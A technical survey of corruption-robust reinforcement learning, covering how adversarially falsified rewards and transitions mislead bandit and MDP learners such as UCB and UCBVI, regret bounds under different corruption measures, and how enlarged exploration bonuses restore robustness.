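# Reinforcement learning from corrupted data: exploration bonuses, pessimism and robust Bellman updates

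## The learning problem, the corruption and the regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns to make decisions by trying them out. The learner takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and uses its record of past actions and rewards to choose better later. Most of the theory assumes that individual rewards are noisy but that the noise comes from a fixed distribution and averages out. Researchers who study corruption drop that assumption for part of the data. They suppose that an adversary, a hypothetical opponent who knows the algorithm, may falsify some of the feedback, and they study how much worse the learner then does.

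Click fraud is the usual example of corrupted data. An advertising platform shows an ad with each page view and earns money if somebody clicks. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and a competing ad gains. The paper's other example involves no malice. Building work next door makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while, which distorts the feedback just as a fake review would.

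Many learners explore by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. The usual bonus covers only random error, but corrupted data can push an estimate much further off. The most direct fix is to enlarge the bonus so that it also covers a stated amount of corruption.

### Bandits and the upper confidence bound

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which exploration matters. A learner has A actions, or "arms" (the picture is a row of slot machines), and T rounds. Arm a pays a noisy reward with an unknown mean r(a) between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Write r⋆ for the highest mean. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = r⋆ − r(a), is the average loss from pulling it once. Regret is the sum of these losses over the whole run:

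Regret(T) = Σₜ (r⋆ − r(aₜ)) = Σₐ Δ(a) · N(a),

where N(a) is the number of times the learner pulled arm a. Every learner has some regret, since it has to find out which arm is best. What matters is the growth. Regret proportional to T means that the learner never stops making the same mistake; regret of order √T means that its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

After N pulls, the average reward r̄(a) is close to the true mean, and a confidence interval states how close. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, work with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and an interval that reaches √(2 log(T²/δ)/N) to either side of the average. Each side fails with probability below δ/T², where δ is a small number that the designer picks. The UCB algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end:

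UCB(a) = r̄(a) + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N(a)).

The second term is the bonus, and choosing the arm with the highest upper end is called optimism. An arm can rank first because its past rewards were high or because the learner has rarely pulled it. In the first case the pull earns reward, and in the second it shrinks the arm's bonus, so the arm falls in the ranking unless it is good.

This gives a limit on how often UCB can pull a poor arm. While the intervals hold, the index of the best arm is at least r⋆, and the index of arm a is at most r(a) plus twice its bonus. So UCB can choose a only while twice the bonus is at least Δ(a), which means for at most about 8 log(T²/δ)/Δ(a)² pulls. With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, an arm with a gap of 0.1 gets at most about 26,000 pulls and costs about 2,600 in regret. Multiplying each count by its gap and adding up, Chen and colleagues obtain an expected regret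 of at most

10 log(T²/δ) · Σ 1/Δ(a), summed over the arms with a positive gap.

This gap-dependent bound grows only with the logarithm of T. It is useless if some gap is nearly zero, but pulling an arm with such a small gap adds almost no regret. The proof therefore splits the arms by whether their gaps are above or below a threshold of order √(A log(T²/δ)/T). Arms with gaps below the threshold add at most the threshold to the regret in each of the T rounds. For arms with larger gaps, the bound on the number of pulls limits the regret. Both parts are of the same order, and together they give a worst-case bound of 8√(AT log(T²/δ)), which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors.

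### Episodes, values and the Bellman update

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, the learner's action can affect later steps by changing the state. There are S states and A actions. At each step the learner sees the current state x, takes an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1 with mean r⋆(x,a), and moves to a random next state with distribution p⋆(x,a). Each episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, so a run of K episodes has T = KH steps. The problem is "tabular" if the sets of states and actions are finite and the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair.

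A policy π prescribes what to do in each state at each step. Its value Vᵖⁱ, the expected total reward of an episode, is what the learner wants to make large. (The papers write the policy as a superscript; below, V(π) means the same.) The Q-function gives the value of one action: the expected reward from taking a in state x at step h and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, value and Q-function satisfy a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the episode, starting with V⋆ₕ₊₁ = 0 at the last step h = H:

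Q⋆ₕ(x,a) = r⋆(x,a) + Σ p⋆(x′|x,a) · V⋆ₕ₊₁(x′), with the sum over next states x′,

V⋆ₕ(x) = the largest Q⋆ₕ(x,a) over all actions a.

One pass of this recursion is a Bellman update. Suppose a state has two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.2, so its Q-value is 0.7. The second gives no reward but leads to a state with value 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise to a state with value 0, so its Q-value is 0.8. The second action is therefore better, and the first has a gap of 0.1. Now suppose that false records lower the estimated probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The second action's estimated Q-value drops to 0.6, so the first action looks better even though every recorded reward is correct.

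The learner knows neither r⋆ nor p⋆. It estimates them by r̂ (average reward) and p̂ (observed frequency of each next state), and it can put these into the Bellman update. UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, does this with a bonus at every step. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it, and Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, write it in this form:

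Q̄(x,a) = r̂(x,a) + p̂(x,a) · V̄ + b(x,a), with b(x,a) ≈ H √(log(SAHT/δ) / N(x,a)).

Here V̄ is the optimistic value at the next step, N(x,a) is the number of visits to the pair, and the learner takes the action with the largest Q̄. The factor H appears because the remaining reward can be as large as H, so a small error in p̂ can shift the estimate by up to H times the size of that error.

Regret is now the sum over episodes of V⋆ − V(πₖ), where πₖ is the policy used in episode k. On clean data, this learner has regret of order √T.

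1. The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, Q̄ is at least Q⋆ everywhere. (The proof goes backwards from the last step.) The regret of an episode is then at most V̄ − V(πₖ), the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy.
2. Following the Bellman update along the episode turns this overestimate into the sum of the bonuses at the pairs the learner visits, up to a constant factor and smaller terms.
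3. The n-th visit to a pair adds about H/√n, so N visits add about 2H√N. There are SA pairs and T visits in all, and the total is largest when the visits are evenly spread, at about 2H√(SAT).

Ignoring logarithms, for large enough T this is the rate of order H√(SAT) that Azar and colleagues prove for the simple bonus. A finer bonus, which replaces the crude factor H with the observed variance of the next state's value, reduces the rate to √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound. Chen and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, so there is more to learn and the rate gains another factor of √H. The whole argument depends on the inequality Q̄ ≥ Q⋆ in step 1, which corrupted data can violate.

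The gap of an action is V⋆ₕ(x) − Q⋆ₕ(x,a), the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Lykouris and colleagues define a problem's "gap complexity" as the sum of H/gap over state-action pairs that are never optimal and H²/(smallest gap) over the rest. When the gaps are large, this sum can be as low as SAH², and the regret then grows with log T instead of √T.

### What the adversary may change

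The nominal MDP is the uncorrupted decision problem. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner faces it in most episodes. Before each episode, the adversary sees the learner's policy and the history, and can replace the nominal MDP for that episode with any other, changing the rewards, the transition probabilities or both. The learner does not know the nominal MDP or which episodes are corrupted. The corruption level C is the number of corrupted episodes. If the adversary corrupts 10 of 1,000 episodes, then C = 10, whether it changed those episodes completely or only lowered one reward in each by 0.01.

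Other models measure the size of the adversary's changes. In the bandit model of Lykouris and colleagues, C is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. If the largest change is 0.5 in each of 40 rounds and zero in the rest, then C = 20.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also start from an amount cₜ for each round, but aggregate it in two ways:

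Cᵃ = Σ cₜ, and Cʳ = √(T · Σ cₜ²).

The letters a and r stand for arithmetic mean and root mean square, and each measure is the corresponding mean multiplied by T. Suppose T = 10,000. If the adversary changes every round by 0.01, then Cᵃ and Cʳ are both 100. If it changes only 100 rounds, each by 1, Cᵃ is 100 but Cʳ is 1,000. A bound in terms of Cʳ is therefore much weaker against concentrated attacks. It is better suited to a model that is slightly wrong all the time, for which the two measures nearly agree.

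For an MDP, cₜ has to cover transitions as well as rewards. Wei and colleagues define it as H times the largest error that the falsification can cause in one Bellman update, over all state-action pairs and all value functions with values between 0 and 1. They scale rewards so that each step's reward is at most 1/H. If only rewards are falsified, cₜ is at most 1, but false transitions can raise it to H because sending the learner to the wrong state can forfeit the rewards from the rest of the episode.

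Corrupted transitions are fundamentally harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If only the rewards are adversarial, a learner can achieve nearly the same regret rate as with clean data, even when the adversary chooses every reward. But no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if the adversary can also change the transitions in every round. Wei and colleagues recount earlier work that showed this first for efficient algorithms and then for all algorithms. Guarantees against corrupted transitions therefore always require C to be limited.

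For a fixed dataset there are no rounds to count. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary inspect N records, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and replace any fraction ε of them with whatever it likes. With 100,000 records and ε = 0.01 it can replace 1,000. That sounds mild. But if the records cover 100 state-action pairs evenly, it is enough to replace everything the dataset holds about one of them. (Learners for this setting usually turn the bonus around and subtract it, which is pessimism.)

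The last choice is what the adversary knows when it acts. In each round, a weak adversary fixes the corruption of every action before the learner draws one, while a strong adversary sees the drawn action first. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) calls these adversaries "oblivious" and "targeted", respectively. Suppose a learner plays some arm with probability 1% in each of 1,000 rounds, and an adversary wants to change every reward from that arm by 1. A strong adversary corrupts only the ten or so rounds in which the learner plays the arm, so the total corruption is about 10. A weak adversary has to commit to corrupting the arm in all 1,000 rounds, so the total is 1,000.

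Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why a strong adversary hurts some algorithms so badly. Learners built for adversarial rewards often divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, which makes the estimate right on average. If an action has probability 1%, one unit of corruption in its reward then moves the estimate by 100. Against a weak adversary, this factor of 100 cancels on average because the action is rarely played. A strong adversary corrupts the reward only when the learner plays that action, so the factor does not cancel.

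*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows how to describe the difference without mentioning what the adversary sees. Suppose every adversary plans a change for each action before the draw. The strong measure, C, counts only the change to the action played, while the weak measure, C∞, counts the largest planned change. Guarantees carry over exactly from one description to the other. In the example above, C is about 10 and C∞ is 1,000.

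### Which rewards the regret counts

When some rewards are false, "reward lost" could refer to the rewards the learner saw or to those the nominal problem would have given. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue for the nominal rewards, because a platform facing click fraud or fake reviews wants to do well with its real users, not on the false data. For Ito, the choice depends on what the adversary changes. If it changes only the learner's observation, the clean losses should count. If it changes the outcome itself, as when a forecaster's prediction really was bad that day, the changed loss should count because the learner actually incurs it.

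For bandits, the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest change in each. This difference can affect how much corruption appears to increase regret. Ito studies the expert problem, a relative of the bandit in which the learner sees the losses of all N actions after each round. The best possible regret on the corrupted losses is of order (log N)/Δ + √(C (log N)/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap. The algorithm that achieves this has a guarantee of order (log N)/Δ + C on the clean losses. Both bounds describe the same algorithm, so the square root does not indicate better protection against corruption.

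When regret is measured on the clean rewards, a loss of order C is unavoidable, as Gupta and colleagues show with a short proof. In their example, one arm always has a clean reward of 0 and the other a clean reward of 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half, which uses C of corruption on average. The arms look identical during these rounds, so the learner picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about C, even if it knows C in advance. This lower bound no longer holds if regret is measured on the corrupted rewards instead. Exp3, a randomised algorithm for fully adversarial bandits, then keeps its regret near √T at any level of corruption. It still loses reward in the clean rounds, but gains in the corrupted rounds offset that loss in the regret calculation.

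For MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues first define regret against the best policy for the MDP actually in effect in each episode. They then switch to the nominal MDP, which adds at most CH to the regret because the total reward in an episode is at most H. From here on, regret means the sum over episodes of V⋆ − V(πₖ) on the nominal MDP, where the learner computes each policy πₖ from true and false data together.

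### One letter, several quantities

Readers need the definition of C to know how much corruption a result allows. Liu and colleagues count five different measures of corruption in earlier work on linear bandits. Their C∞ is close to what older bandit papers call C.

| Work | Measure of corruption | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (bandits) | C: sum of the largest change to any arm in each round | T rounds |
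| Gupta and colleagues | C: the same sum | T rounds |
| Lykouris and colleagues (MDPs) | C: number of corrupted episodes | T = KH steps |
| Wei and colleagues | Cᵃ: sum of cₜ; Cʳ: √(T · sum of cₜ²) | T episodes |
| Liu and colleagues | C: sum of changes to the action played; C∞: sum of the largest changes | T rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | ε: fraction of records replaced | N records |

Ten fully rewritten episodes give C = 10 under the definition of Lykouris and colleagues, but can give Cᵃ = 10(H + 1) under that of Wei and colleagues, which is 210 for a horizon of H = 20. The two papers also scale regret differently, because total reward per episode is at most H in one and at most 1 in the other.

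### Linear features and uncertainty by direction

Visit counts don't help when there are so many states that the learner rarely sees the same one twice. The standard solution is to assume a linear MDP, in which each state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(x,a) of d numbers. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, the mean reward is φ(x,a)·θ and the probability of moving to x′ is φ(x,a)·μ(x′), with θ and μ unknown. The Bellman update of any value function V is then φ(x,a)·w, where w = θ + Σ μ(x′)V(x′). Each update therefore has only d unknowns, however many states there are, and the learner can estimate them by least-squares regression.

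The count N(x,a) then needs a replacement, which comes from the matrix

Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

with the sum over all past observations and a small λ > 0 that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty about a pair is the norm of its features under the inverse of this matrix, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). It is small if the learner has seen a lot of data in the direction of φ, and large if it has not. Take d = 2, λ = 1 and 99 past observations, all with features (1, 0). Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The norm of (1, 0) is 0.1 and the norm of (0, 1) is 1. A pair halfway between them, with features (0.71, 0.71), has a norm of about 0.71: the well-known half of it contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty.

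The tabular case is the special case of the linear one in which every state-action pair has its own coordinate. The norm is then 1/√(N(x,a) + λ), which is the count-based bonus without its constants. A bonus proportional to the norm turns UCBVI into its linear counterpart, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds). On clean data, LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³T) times a power of H. For fixed datasets, Zhang and colleagues use the average of φφᵀ instead of the sum. Its smallest eigenvalue, ξ, measures coverage in the direction the data cover least. Because features have length at most 1, the norm is at most 1/√(Nξ) for every pair.

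In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector in d dimensions and its mean reward is linear in that vector. The best possible regret in this setting depends on the strength of the adversary. Liu and colleagues prove that it is of order d√T + √d·C∞ under the weak measure and d√T + dC under the strong one, up to logarithmic factors. At d = 100, each unit of corruption therefore adds ten times as much to the bound under the strong measure. Di and Gu showed in 2026 that d√T + dC is attainable even if an adversary also chooses the clean rewards, though their method is too slow to run in practice for general action sets.

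Only a learner that randomises can achieve the better rate. UCB computes its next arm from the record, so an adversary that knows the algorithm and the record can predict that arm without seeing it. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm for linear bandits has a worst-case regret of at least order d√T + dC∞, so the weak adversary is as dangerous as the strong one against such algorithms.

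## Why plain optimism fails, and why plain elimination fails too

The bonus in UCB corrects for unlucky early samples. If a good arm gives low rewards at first, its bonus grows while the learner plays other arms, and eventually the learner tries it again and gets a fairer sample. But the learner returns to the arm so rarely that an adversary can corrupt all of these later samples too, with very little total corruption.

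### Two arms and about 110 false rewards

Take two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 and a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, write the index of UCB1, the textbook version of UCB, as

r̄(a) + c √(ln t / N(a)),

where t is the current round. The usual choice is c = √2. On clean data the learner then pulls the worse arm at most about 8 ln T/0.4² ≈ 690 times, so its regret is at most about 280.

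Now suppose that an adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it, and leaves the other arm alone. The better arm's average is 0, so its index is just the bonus. The other arm soon has hundreds of thousands of pulls and an index close to 0.5. UCB returns to the better arm only when √(2 ln t/N) reaches 0.5, so its pull count N never gets much above 8 ln t. Since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, this is about 110 pulls in the whole run. In every other round the learner pulls the arm whose mean reward is 0.4 lower, so its total regret is about 400,000. The adversary has lowered about 110 rewards by 0.9 on average, so the total corruption is only about 100.

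The learner also returns to the better arm less and less often. It goes back only after t has grown by a factor of about e^(1/8), or 13%, so late in the run it goes more than 100,000 rounds without checking that arm. A wider confidence interval hardly helps. With log(T²/δ) in place of ln t and δ = 0.01, the adversary has to falsify about 260 rewards instead of 110. It also makes no difference whether the adversary is weak or strong, because UCB does not randomise.

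In their bandit paper, Lykouris and colleagues attribute the problem to such learners basing most of their decisions on a few early observations. They also prove a lower bound that applies to more than UCB. Suppose a learner's regret on clean data is at most of order (log T)/Δ in every two-arm problem with gap Δ. It can then pull the worse arm only about (log T)/Δ² times, so it must hardly pull that arm during some long stretch of rounds. An adversary can corrupt the rounds before this stretch to make the better arm look like the worse one, and the learner will then barely test it during the stretch. For some C that grows as a power of T, the resulting regret is of order C with constant probability, even if regret is calculated from the corrupted rewards.

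### The cost of misleading a learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers a strong adversary that does not know the mean rewards and wants the learner to pull one particular inferior arm in nearly every round. The paper proves that changes to the rewards totaling order log T are enough against UCB, and also against ε-greedy, a simple algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward and otherwise picks one at random. The adversary needs to change rewards only when the learner pulls some other arm, and a learner with low regret pulls the arms that look worse only about log T times.

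Misleading UCB takes less corruption than misleading ε-greedy. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total corruption needed against UCB to about √(log T) and proved that no attack can do much better. Against ε-greedy, an attack needs total corruption of at least order Δ log T, because random exploration keeps producing clean samples that the adversary must corrupt.

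These results allow rewards of any size, so an adversary can change a single observation by a large amount. In the two-arm example, changing the reward from the better arm's first pull to about −4.8, a change of less than 6, would stop UCB from pulling that arm again for the rest of the run. When rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the adversary needs the 110 pulls.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives one form of a more general theorem. If a learner has regret R without corruption, a strong adversary can make its regret proportional to T with total corruption of order R. A learner that does better on clean data can therefore be misled with less corruption. Protection is still possible, but it requires extra exploration even when nobody is attacking.

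In a bandit with separate arms, the adversary can lower one arm's apparent reward without affecting the others. Linear features take away some of this freedom, because a false reward for one action also changes what the learner infers about actions with similar features. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, use this to work out which linear MDPs are vulnerable to false rewards. They fix a target policy and look for false reward parameters that meet two conditions:

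- The rewards of the target policy's own actions stay as they are, so the adversary pays nothing when the learner follows it.
- In every state that the target policy visits, its action looks better than all others by a margin of at least ε.

Finding the largest possible ε is a convex quadratic program. If this maximum is positive, the adversary can steer any learner with sublinear regret to the target policy using total corruption that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the total corruption must grow in proportion to T, even against plain LSVI-UCB.

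An attack can be impossible for some target actions. Suppose three actions have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third action's reward is always the average of the other two, so no parameters can make it strictly the best, and the adversary cannot steer the learner to it with little corruption. But this protects the learner only against that target. If the true rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the adversary can still steer the learner to the second action by making the rewards of the first and third appear to be 0 and 0.05.

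### Elimination and random sampling

Action elimination is the main alternative to optimism in bandits. The learner keeps a list of active arms and samples them evenly. When one arm's confidence interval lies entirely below another's, the learner removes the lower arm from the list. On clean data the regret is of order Σ (log T)/Δ(a), the same as for UCB.

Plain elimination is no safer. If the learner in the two-arm example pulls its active arms in a fixed rotation and uses the same intervals, it eliminates the better arm once the half-width of each interval falls below 0.25, which happens after 32 ln T ≈ 440 pulls of each arm. The adversary has to falsify four times as many rewards as against UCB, but it can then stop, because the learner never returns to an eliminated arm.

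Random sampling helps against a weak adversary, because most of its changes to a rarely played arm fall in rounds when that arm isn't played. Gupta and colleagues show that if an arm is pulled about n times, at random, in a block of N rounds, and the adversary's corruption in that block totals C, then the arm's average is off by at most about 2C/N, apart from random error. An adversary that could aim its changes would shift the average by C/n. With N = 10,000, n = 100 and C = 50, the error is at most 0.01 instead of 0.5.

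This dilution is weak at the start, when the learner still plays every arm often. In the two-arm example, the adversary can simply falsify the better arm's reward in each of the first 900 or so rounds, half of which the learner spends on that arm, and the learner still strikes it off for good. Lykouris and colleagues get around this by running several eliminating learners in parallel and choosing the more cautious ones so rarely that little corruption reaches them. Their regret bound, without logarithmic factors, is of order

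A · C · Σ 1/Δ(a),

for C ≥ 1, with the sum over the inferior arms. The dependence on C is multiplicative.

Gupta and colleagues made the corruption term in the regret bound additive with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never eliminates an arm. It runs in epochs, each about four times as long as the last. In each epoch it pulls an arm roughly 1/(estimated gap)² times, at random moments, using gaps estimated from the previous epoch alone. An arm that looks bad therefore still gets a few pulls, and old corrupted rewards drop out of the estimates. To keep BARBAR on the wrong arm in the two-arm example, a weak adversary has to reduce the better arm's reward by about 0.4 in every round before the last epoch, or roughly the first 250,000 rounds. The total corruption is then on the order of 100,000, about a thousand times what it takes to mislead UCB.

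The regret of BARBAR is, again without logarithmic factors, of order

A · C + Σ 1/Δ(a).

The two bounds differ most when the gaps are small. Gaps of √(A/T) are the hardest case for clean data. With T = 1,000,000 and A = 10, the regret without corruption is then √(AT), or about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. One unit of corruption raises the multiplicative bound to about 32,000. The additive bound stays at the same order as on clean data until C reaches √(T/A), or about 316.

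The factor A in front of C arises because an adversary can use its whole budget in one epoch to make the best arm look worthless. All arms then appear equally good, so BARBAR makes the next epoch about A times as long and pulls every arm about C times. Gupta and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid this. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, avoid it by fixing the length of each epoch in advance and giving the spare pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This gives regret of order C + Σ (log² T)/Δ(a), plus a term that does not depend on T. They report that earlier methods had already achieved C + Σ (log T)/Δ(a), but that these methods solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) describes an algorithm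 that also avoids the extra logarithm and needs only about A additions or multiplications per round.

All of this protection relies on the adversary being weak. Wang and colleagues show that a strong adversary raises the unavoidable loss from order C to order A · C, even if the learner knows C.

### The combination lock

With 10 arms, a learner that samples uniformly at random from its active arms tries each one at least once every ten rounds on average. In an MDP, however, a reward may depend on a whole sequence of actions, and choosing actions uniformly at random at every step may almost never produce that sequence.

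In their paper on MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem called a combination lock. It has H states in a row and a sink. In each state of the row, one action leads to the next state, and the other A − 1 lead to the sink, where the learner stays without reward until the episode ends. The only reward is 1, for the correct action in the last state. The best policy gets this reward in every episode, while a learner that picks every action at random gets it with probability 1/Aᴴ.

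Elimination doesn't help, because the learner can't rule out any action until it has found the full combination. In a second MDP that is identical except that the final reward is 0, all actions are equally good, so a learner with valid confidence intervals has to keep them all. Until the learner finds the full combination, its data look the same in both MDPs, so it has to keep every action in the real lock too.

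The proof requires only that the intervals hold throughout with probability at least 1/2. Over K ≤ Aᴴ/4 episodes of random choice, the probability of finding the combination is at most K/Aᴴ ≤ 1/4. So with probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the learner eliminates nothing and doesn't find the combination in any of the K episodes. Its expected regret is therefore at least (1 − 1/Aᴴ) · K/4 ≥ K/8.

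An example with A = 4, H = 10 and no corrupted data has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. The bound applies to runs of up to 262,144 episodes, and at that length it guarantees a regret of at least 32,768. The real loss is much larger. If the intervals always hold, the learner has a 78% chance of no success in all 262,144 episodes, so its expected regret is at least about 204,000.

An optimistic learner handles the lock well. An action it has never tried has a large bonus, and the Bellman update passes that bonus back to earlier states. The learner therefore repeats the steps it has already worked out and then tries something new. Lykouris and colleagues count combination locks among the problems whose gap complexity is as low as SAH², which makes the regret equally low up to logarithmic factors. With 11 states, 4 actions and H = 10, SAH² is 4,400. With 21 states and H = 20, it is 33,600,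 while the number of episodes for which elimination can remain stuck rises to about 275 billion.

But an optimistic learner is still as easy to mislead as in the bandit. Suppose the first state also has an exit that gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to the sink. The adversary then only has to hide the final reward when the learner reaches it. After a number of such visits that grows with log T, the learner takes the exit in nearly every later episode and loses 0.5 each time.

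Exp3-style bandit algorithms cope with corrupted rewards by randomising, but Lykouris and colleagues point out that nobody knew how to make them use feedback from corrupted transitions. A robust learner for MDPs therefore needs directed exploration to reach rewards many steps away, and protection against false data from the few visits on which its later choices depend. Lykouris and colleagues protect the learner by combining optimism with layers of learners that restrict one another's actions, but if the designer can bound the corruption in advance, a larger exploration bonus is enough.

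## Enlarging the bonus when the amount of corruption is known

A limited amount of corruption can move an average only so far. Suppose an arm has N recorded rewards and the adversary has changed them by at most C in total. Their sum is then off by at most C and their average by at most C/N. A designer who is confident that C stays below some number can choose that number as the tolerance c̄ and add c̄/N to the ordinary bonus:

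UCB(a) = r̄(a) + √(2 ln t / N(a)) + c̄ / N(a).

As long as C ≤ c̄, this enlarged bonus covers both the random error and the largest error the adversary could cause. The index of the best arm is again at least r⋆, and the rest of the UCB proof holds with the larger bonus. The argument does not depend on when the adversary acted or whether it saw the learner's choice first, so the enlarged bonus also works against a strong adversary.

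In their bandit paper, Lykouris and colleagues first used the extra term to make arm elimination robust to corruption. If each arm's confidence interval extends √(log(2AT/δ)/N) + C/N on either side of its estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm never eliminates the best arm. They also point out that the tolerance need not cover the total corruption, because only false rewards for an arm affect that arm's estimate. If an adversary spreads 110 units of corruption evenly over ten arms, a tolerance of 11 is enough.

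### The two arms again

Suppose the arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the run lasts 1,000,000 rounds, and an adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0 the first 110 times the learner pulls it. With ordinary UCB, about this many false rewards cause roughly 400,000 in regret. The enlarged bonus uses c̄ = 110.

The learner reaches the last false reward after about 300 rounds, 190 of which it has spent on the worse arm. The better arm's average is 0 at this point. Under the ordinary bonus its index would be 0.32, and the learner would leave it alone for a very long time. But the corruption term adds 110/110 = 1, so the index is 1.32 and the learner soon tries the arm again. From now on the rewards are true. After n clean pulls, the average and the corruption term add up to

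(0.9n + 110) / (n + 110),

which is always above 0.9. The worse arm cannot keep up with that for long, because its own index falls towards 0.5 as the learner pulls it. After about 140 clean pulls, even the plain average of the better arm is back above 0.5.

The price is that the worse arm has a larger bonus too. UCB can pull an arm with gap Δ only while twice the bonus is at least Δ, and solving for N gives a limit of

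N = (√(2 ln T) + √(2 ln T + 2c̄Δ))² / Δ².

With c̄ = 0 this is the usual 8 ln T/Δ², or about 690 pulls. With only the corruption term in the bonus, the limit would be 2c̄/Δ, or 550 pulls. The limit with both terms is somewhat more than the sum of these two, and the number of extra pulls due to corruption lies between 2c̄/Δ and 4c̄/Δ. Here the limit rises to about 1,600 pulls, and the limit on regret rises from about 280 to about 640.

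Each extra pull costs Δ, so the extra regret is between 2c̄ and 4c̄ per inferior arm, whatever the gap. The first analysis was looser than this. Lykouris and colleagues bounded the number of pulls by a multiple of (log T + C)/Δ², which gives a corruption cost of C/Δ for each arm, and remarked later in the paper that the division by Δ was unnecessary. For a gap of 0.01 that is a hundredfold difference. Wang and colleagues supplied the proof, for elimination with the same wide intervals, and obtained regret of order

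Σ (log T)/Δ(a) + A · C

against a strong adversary. This matches their lower bound up to constants. They also add a stopping rule to the elimination, which gives a bound without gaps, √(AT log T) + A · C.

The corruption term matters mostly at the start. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the random-error term only in proportion to 1/√N, so the two are equal at N = c̄²/(2 ln T). For c̄ = 110 this is about 440 pulls:

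| Pulls of the arm | Random-error term | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 440 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An arm with 10,000 pulls has nearly the same bonus as under ordinary UCB. But the crossing point grows with the square of the tolerance c̄, reaching about 44,000 pulls at c̄ = 1,100.

### The bonus in an MDP

A false record can do more damage in an MDP. It can shift an estimate by up to H instead of 1, because a false next state misrepresents all the reward still to come. A single corrupted episode can also contain H false records, and they may all concern the same state-action pair. So C corrupted episodes can shift the estimated Q-value of a pair with N visits by CH · H/N = CH²/N. In an appendix to their paper on MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues therefore run UCBVI with the bonus

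b(x,a) = min{ H, 2H √(2 ln(64SAHT²/δ) / N(x,a)) + c̄H² / N(x,a) },

where c̄ is a tolerance in corrupted episodes. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. (If the adversary could falsify only rewards, each record would be off by at most 1 and c̄H/N would be enough.)

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit problem, the adversary also influences what data the learner collects, because a false transition changes which state the learner visits next. Lykouris and colleagues deal with this by comparing the real record with an imaginary one. At every step of a corrupted episode, they keep the state and the action but replace the reward with its nominal mean and draw the next state from p⋆. The imaginary outcome follows the nominal MDP however the learner reached that state, so the standard bounds on random error apply to averages of such outcomes. The real averages differ from the imaginary ones in at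 most CH records, each by at most H.

It remains to show that a valid bonus at each pair makes the whole value estimate optimistic. The proof runs backwards through the episode:

1. After the last step, V̄ and V⋆ are both 0.
2. Suppose V̄ ≥ V⋆ at step h + 1. The entries of p̂ are observed frequencies, which cannot be negative even when some of the records are false. So p̂ · V̄ ≥ p̂ · V⋆.
3. The bonus is at least the error of r̂ + p̂ · V⋆ as an estimate of r⋆ + p⋆ · V⋆. Adding it gives Q̄ ≥ r⋆ + p⋆ · V⋆ = Q⋆ at step h.
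4. The largest Q̄ over all actions is then at least the largest Q⋆, so V̄ ≥ V⋆ at step h as well.

Capping the bonus at H does no harm, because no Q-value exceeds H. In the third step, the bonus has to cover the error for only one value function, V⋆, which does not depend on the data. A bonus that covered every value function at once would need another factor of about √S in the random-error term. The corruption term would not change, because the bound of H per false record holds for any value function.

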